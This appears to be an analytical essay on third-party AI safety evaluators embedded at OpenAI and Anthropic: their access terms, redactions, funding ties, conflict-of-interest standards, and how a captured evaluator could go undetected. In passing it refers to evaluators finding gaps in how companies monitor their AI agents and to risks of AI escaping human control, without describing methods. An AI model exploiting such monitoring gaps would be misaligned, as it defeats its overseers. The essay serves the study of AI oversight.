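| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers, but also publishes |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detail on who controls what. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends, and it decides on any request for more access. It pays for computing but not for Transluce's work. Transluce will publish which requests OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

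Apollo Research can't publish what it learns from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may say so. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes these terms and considers all four evaluators credible, but thinks the programme falls short of Altman's promise.

In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objects that only two of the four evaluators seem free to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, which would discourage employees who want to report a problem quietly. OpenAI replied that no standards for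 embedded evaluation exist yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

Redactions can remove a lot even when the evaluator has wide access. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic let METR share its highest-level conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR was free to disclose the redactions and published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers know roughly how much is missing, but they have to trust METR about what the missing evidence shows.

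OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before evaluators publish them, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. A delay is reasonable for a security flaw that attackers could use, but harder to justify for a finding that bears on whether to release a model next week.

Transluce can bypass OpenAI's managers by taking disputes to the Safety and Security Committee, an independent committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee will also receive the full, unredacted report. This is probably the best safeguard in the agreement, because people who don't run the company day to day can compare the public version with the original, although they still belong to OpenAI's own structure.

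### Why so few organisations get the work

Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was writing personally, points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods yet for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to escape human control. Because there is no standard test that anyone could run, a company has to find evaluators whose judgment others already trust, and there aren't many of them.

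The need for access limits the field further. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 model evaluations since 2023. METR did 12 of them, including all those of American companies' models, in partnership with the developer. The other three covered models from DeepSeek and Qwen, whose weights anyone can download. Past access also makes an evaluator more experienced and better known, which makes it the obvious choice next time. Similarly, the top-scoring peer in the EigenTrust simulations ended up with nearly all the work.

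The first evaluations were also much weaker than the current ones. In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR asked people not to think of it as having audited GPT-4 or Claude. It had worked under a confidentiality agreement, with no right to tell outsiders what it found and too little access for a proper evaluation. Its reputation has since given it some bargaining power, which is a point in favour of established evaluators, because a company would have more trouble ignoring METR than an unknown organisation.

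Relying on one evaluator at several companies also makes that evaluator a more attractive target, because an intruder might learn the secrets of more than one AI company or find out what the evaluator is about to test. In March 2026, attackers stole a key that let them use public AI models at METR's expense. In May, others probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection METR had exposed by mistake. METR (2026) believes the attackers got no sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security.

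### The case against METR's independence

The newsletter writer SE Gyges made the case against METR in September, a month before Anthropic published its terms. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR has close ties to Anthropic, too few staff, and only powers that Anthropic can take away.

METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. In *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, Curi (2026) reports that a lead outside investigator of the Hugging Face attack is married to Paul Christiano, who joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR answered that Christiano joined after the investigation ended. Curi also reports that an employee recently left Anthropic for METR.

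The charge is weaker on money. METR has not accepted funding from AI companies and can't take donations from employees of the leading ones. It uses "significant free tokens" from the companies, meaning free use of their models. Gyges is right that these are worth money, and METR doesn't publish how much. But METR needs to run the models to test them, so some free use is hard to avoid.

Gyges also traces $10 million of METR's funding to a programme at the RAND Corporation, which got the money from Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work. Coefficient's main donors have invested in Anthropic, and its former chief executive now works there and is married to Anthropic's president. Gyges suspects that the funders always meant the money for METR but admits to having no proof. For comparison, METR's *Updates* reported around $71 million in new funding commitments over six months. METR's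 ban covers donations from company employees, but a foundation whose donors own shares in a company could still have an interest in how METR rates that company.

Gyges is partly right that METR has too few staff. Gyges jokes that its relevant staff might not be enough for a poker game, but METR lists 27 technical staff and has placed six at Anthropic. Those six can check selected claims, but they can't supervise the company, because that would mean following the work of thousands of people.

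Transluce has a more direct financial connection to the companies than METR does. Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* discloses that employees of Anthropic gave 32% of its revenue in 2025 and employees of OpenAI gave 6%. These donations had no conditions, and none came from the companies themselves. Transluce is now evaluating OpenAI, so the larger share came from employees of its client's competitor. The donations could in principle bias Transluce for or against OpenAI, and they are large enough that losing them would hurt it financially.

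In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that investors in AI companies fund charities, the charities fund evaluators, and staff move among all three. One METR board member, for example, used to advise Transluce. Bak-Coleman asks how people would react if oil companies' investors funded the groups that inspected oil companies. In Bak-Coleman's view, it doesn't matter much whether any particular person is honest, because the public has no good reason to trust the arrangement.

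This argument concerns both actual influence and the appearance of it, which need different evidence. Because they share a funder, METR, Apollo and Transluce could be less independent of one another than they appear, just as AI judges from different companies often share errors. But a shared funder does not show that an evaluator has softened a finding.

### The reply that nobody else can do it

Defenders of the current evaluators argue that the field has always been small and close-knit, and that people who have worked at AI companies are well suited to assessing their models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) adds that evaluators need access to more than the finished model. Testing a finished model could not have caught the behaviour behind the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. Risks can also come from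 how a company uses a model internally or from gaps in its monitoring, and an outsider with only the final model can't see either.

METR's record partly supports this reply. METR has publicly reported finding weaknesses in the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their own AI agents. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, it also said publicly that Anthropic's report had not adequately supported its conclusion about the danger of AI that automates AI research. METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise the report.

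A thoroughly captured evaluator would be unlikely to publish such criticism. But a company can tolerate a finding that its report was badly argued, or that its monitoring has a gap it can now fix, and neither finding blocked a release. METR's record is good evidence that it will criticise Anthropic, but much weaker evidence of what it would do if a finding threatened billions of dollars in revenue.

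Apollo's argument shows that evaluators need deep access, but not that these groups are the only ones who could use it. Companies could give the same access to university researchers or government institutes, and some would learn the work as METR did. Expertise from inside the industry is harder to replace quickly. A rule that excluded everyone who had worked at an AI company in the past four years might leave an evaluator with nobody who understands how these companies train their models.

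A sensible compromise would be to let such people advise on technical questions but not decide the verdict. Similarly, when two American heart associations write medical guidelines, panel members with a relevant commercial tie can join the discussion but can't vote on the recommendations that tie affects (Bak-Coleman, 2026, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*).

### The AI Evaluator Forum's letter and standard

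In September 2026, more than 100 people signed an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The forum is a group of twelve research organisations. The signatories included the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, along with staff of METR, Transluce and SecureBio, all signing in a personal capacity. They asked for five things:

1. Evaluators should be independent of the companies, with full editorial control, no other significant business with them and no payment that depends on the findings.
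2. Each company should embed several evaluating organisations, and encourage them to publish where they disagree with one another or with the company's staff.
3. Evaluators should disclose their methods, findings and terms, and be able to speak directly to the company's board. Redactions should be limited in time and protect only critical interests, such as security and customers' data.
4. Companies should not be able to retaliate, for instance by suing, and evaluators should have funding that survives an unflattering report.
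5. Evaluators should have the same access as the company's own senior risk assessors, apart from customers' and other outsiders' sensitive data.

Both companies now use several evaluators, so they meet part of the second condition. OpenAI's terms for Transluce clearly fail the fifth condition. The terms also allow redaction of "other non-public information", which is much broader than the letter's list, and rule out publishing any results on models that OpenAI uses only internally, where Apollo expects some of the worst risks to arise first.

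The letter mentions AEF-1, the forum's standard for independent evaluation, as an example of terms others could adopt. Among other things, it requires evaluators to publish a conflict-of-interest policy and complete a checklist. Bak-Coleman found several gaps in it.

The checklist covers whether any evaluator currently works for the company or a direct competitor, but not recent or upcoming jobs. METR could therefore correctly answer "No" for its November assessment of Anthropic, even though one evaluator was discussing a job there. METR disclosed the talks in the same report, so readers weren't misled, but they couldn't have learned about the talks from the checklist alone. Bak-Coleman also points to a former OpenAI employee who joined METR and contributed to a report that covered OpenAI. The earlier job didn't appear on that report's checklist. The scientific journal *PNAS* asks authors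 about competing interests from the previous 48 months, and a similar question would cover both cases.

AEF-1 bars evaluators that are financially controlled by the company they evaluate, but it leaves another gap by allowing a rival to control them. The evaluator would only have to disclose the rival's shareholding. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025, and Goodfire now works inside OpenAI, though nothing suggests that Anthropic controls Goodfire. OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire turned it down. An evaluator that might sell itself to the company it judges has a reason to stay on good terms with that company.

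The prospect of future access seems to be the hardest gap to close. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the six-week pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027, but they haven't settled the details. Transluce will therefore write its first report while OpenAI is still deciding how much access to give it next. Disclosure wouldn't remove the resulting pressure to be lenient, but a contract that fixed the second assessment before the first began would remove much of it, because OpenAI could no longer respond to a harsh report by offering less access.

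### Bank examiners and credit-rating agencies

Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Gyges objects that bank supervisors work for the government and have legal power. Credit-rating agencies, which grade how likely borrowers are to repay their debts, are another useful comparison because the borrower usually chooses the agency.

| Judge | Who appoints it | Who pays | What it can do |
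|---|---|---|---|
| US bank examiner | A government regulator | Often the banks, through compulsory fees | Require changes, though detailed findings stay confidential |
| Credit-rating agency | Usually the borrower | Usually the borrower | Publish a rating |
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | METR's donors, with free tokens from companies | Publish findings, subject to redaction |
| Accenture at Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | Evaluate, with narrower rights to publish |

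Banks' fees help pay for their own examiners, but a bank can't withhold the fee or replace an examiner it finds too strict, so payment by the judged party isn't always a problem. The Gujarat pollution audits improved under a similar arrangement, with auditors paid centrally and assigned from outside. US law also bars a bank's senior examiner from taking a job at that bank for a year after leaving the regulator, a kind of rule AEF-1 lacks.

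Credit ratings show what can happen without these protections. Borrowers could ask several agencies for a preliminary view and hire the one that offered the best rating. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the three agencies that dominated the market gave top ratings to many securities based on risky mortgages, even though each agency had a valuable reputation to protect. They downgraded the securities when homeowners stopped paying. In 2010, the US Senate voted to have a board assign agencies to some securities, but the final law called for a study first and the regulator did not adopt the plan.

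METR is in a better position than a rating agency because it doesn't need Anthropic's money. But it needs Anthropic's permission to enter, which makes it more like a rating agency than a bank examiner, and it can't order Anthropic to do anything. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that such evaluations may achieve little if companies give the findings little weight in their decisions.

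Government appointment isn't enough by itself either. After Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, the Federal Reserve concluded that its supervisors had found problems there but had not made the bank fix them quickly enough. Examiners' findings are confidential, so depositors could not have known about them. AI evaluators have roughly the opposite powers, since they can warn the public but can't compel the company to fix problems. Oversight that combined both powers would be stronger than oversight with only one.

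### How a captured evaluator would look from outside

The current agreements are fairly good at exposing company interference. If OpenAI refuses Transluce access to something important, or Anthropic redacts the evidence behind a conclusion, the evaluator can tell the public. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to explain such limits as an essential part of its agreement.

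They are much worse at exposing an evaluator that has become too lenient toward the company. Such an evaluator wouldn't ask for the awkward records, so it would have no company refusals to report. It could look mainly at the areas where the company does well, or describe a serious problem as a matter for further research. Most of the evidence might be confidential for good reasons, so readers would see only a careful report with a reassuring conclusion, much like the one an honest evaluator would write after finding nothing wrong.

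A second evaluator helps, but less if the same pressure could capture both. Suppose a company's safety claim has a 20% chance of being false. Each evaluator has a 25% chance of being captured, and a captured evaluator accepts every claim. An honest evaluator notices a false claim 80% of the time and never rejects a true one. Honest evaluators miss false claims independently of each other.

| Favourable reports | Chance that the claim is still false |
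|---|---|
| None yet | 20% |
| One evaluator | 9.1% |
| Two, each captured or not independently of the other | 3.8% |
| Two, either both captured or both honest | 6.5% |

If a single funder or the fear of losing access could capture both evaluators at once, the second report adds less than half as much reassurance as it otherwise would. The calculation also assumes that both evaluators check the same claim. OpenAI's four evaluators have mostly separate tasks, so if METR missed something in the largest training run, Transluce might not be looking there. Apollo's and METR's work may overlap, since both will examine misbehaviour during training. A clear disagreement between them would be informative.

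A company could create more overlap without the expense of a second full assessment. It could give a random sample of one evaluator's evidence, including the redacted parts, to a second evaluator that shares no funders with the first and doesn't know its verdict. The second evaluator would need security clearance from the company. A third party should draw the sample and pick the second evaluator, because a company that controlled both could steer the check away from whatever the first evaluator had overlooked.
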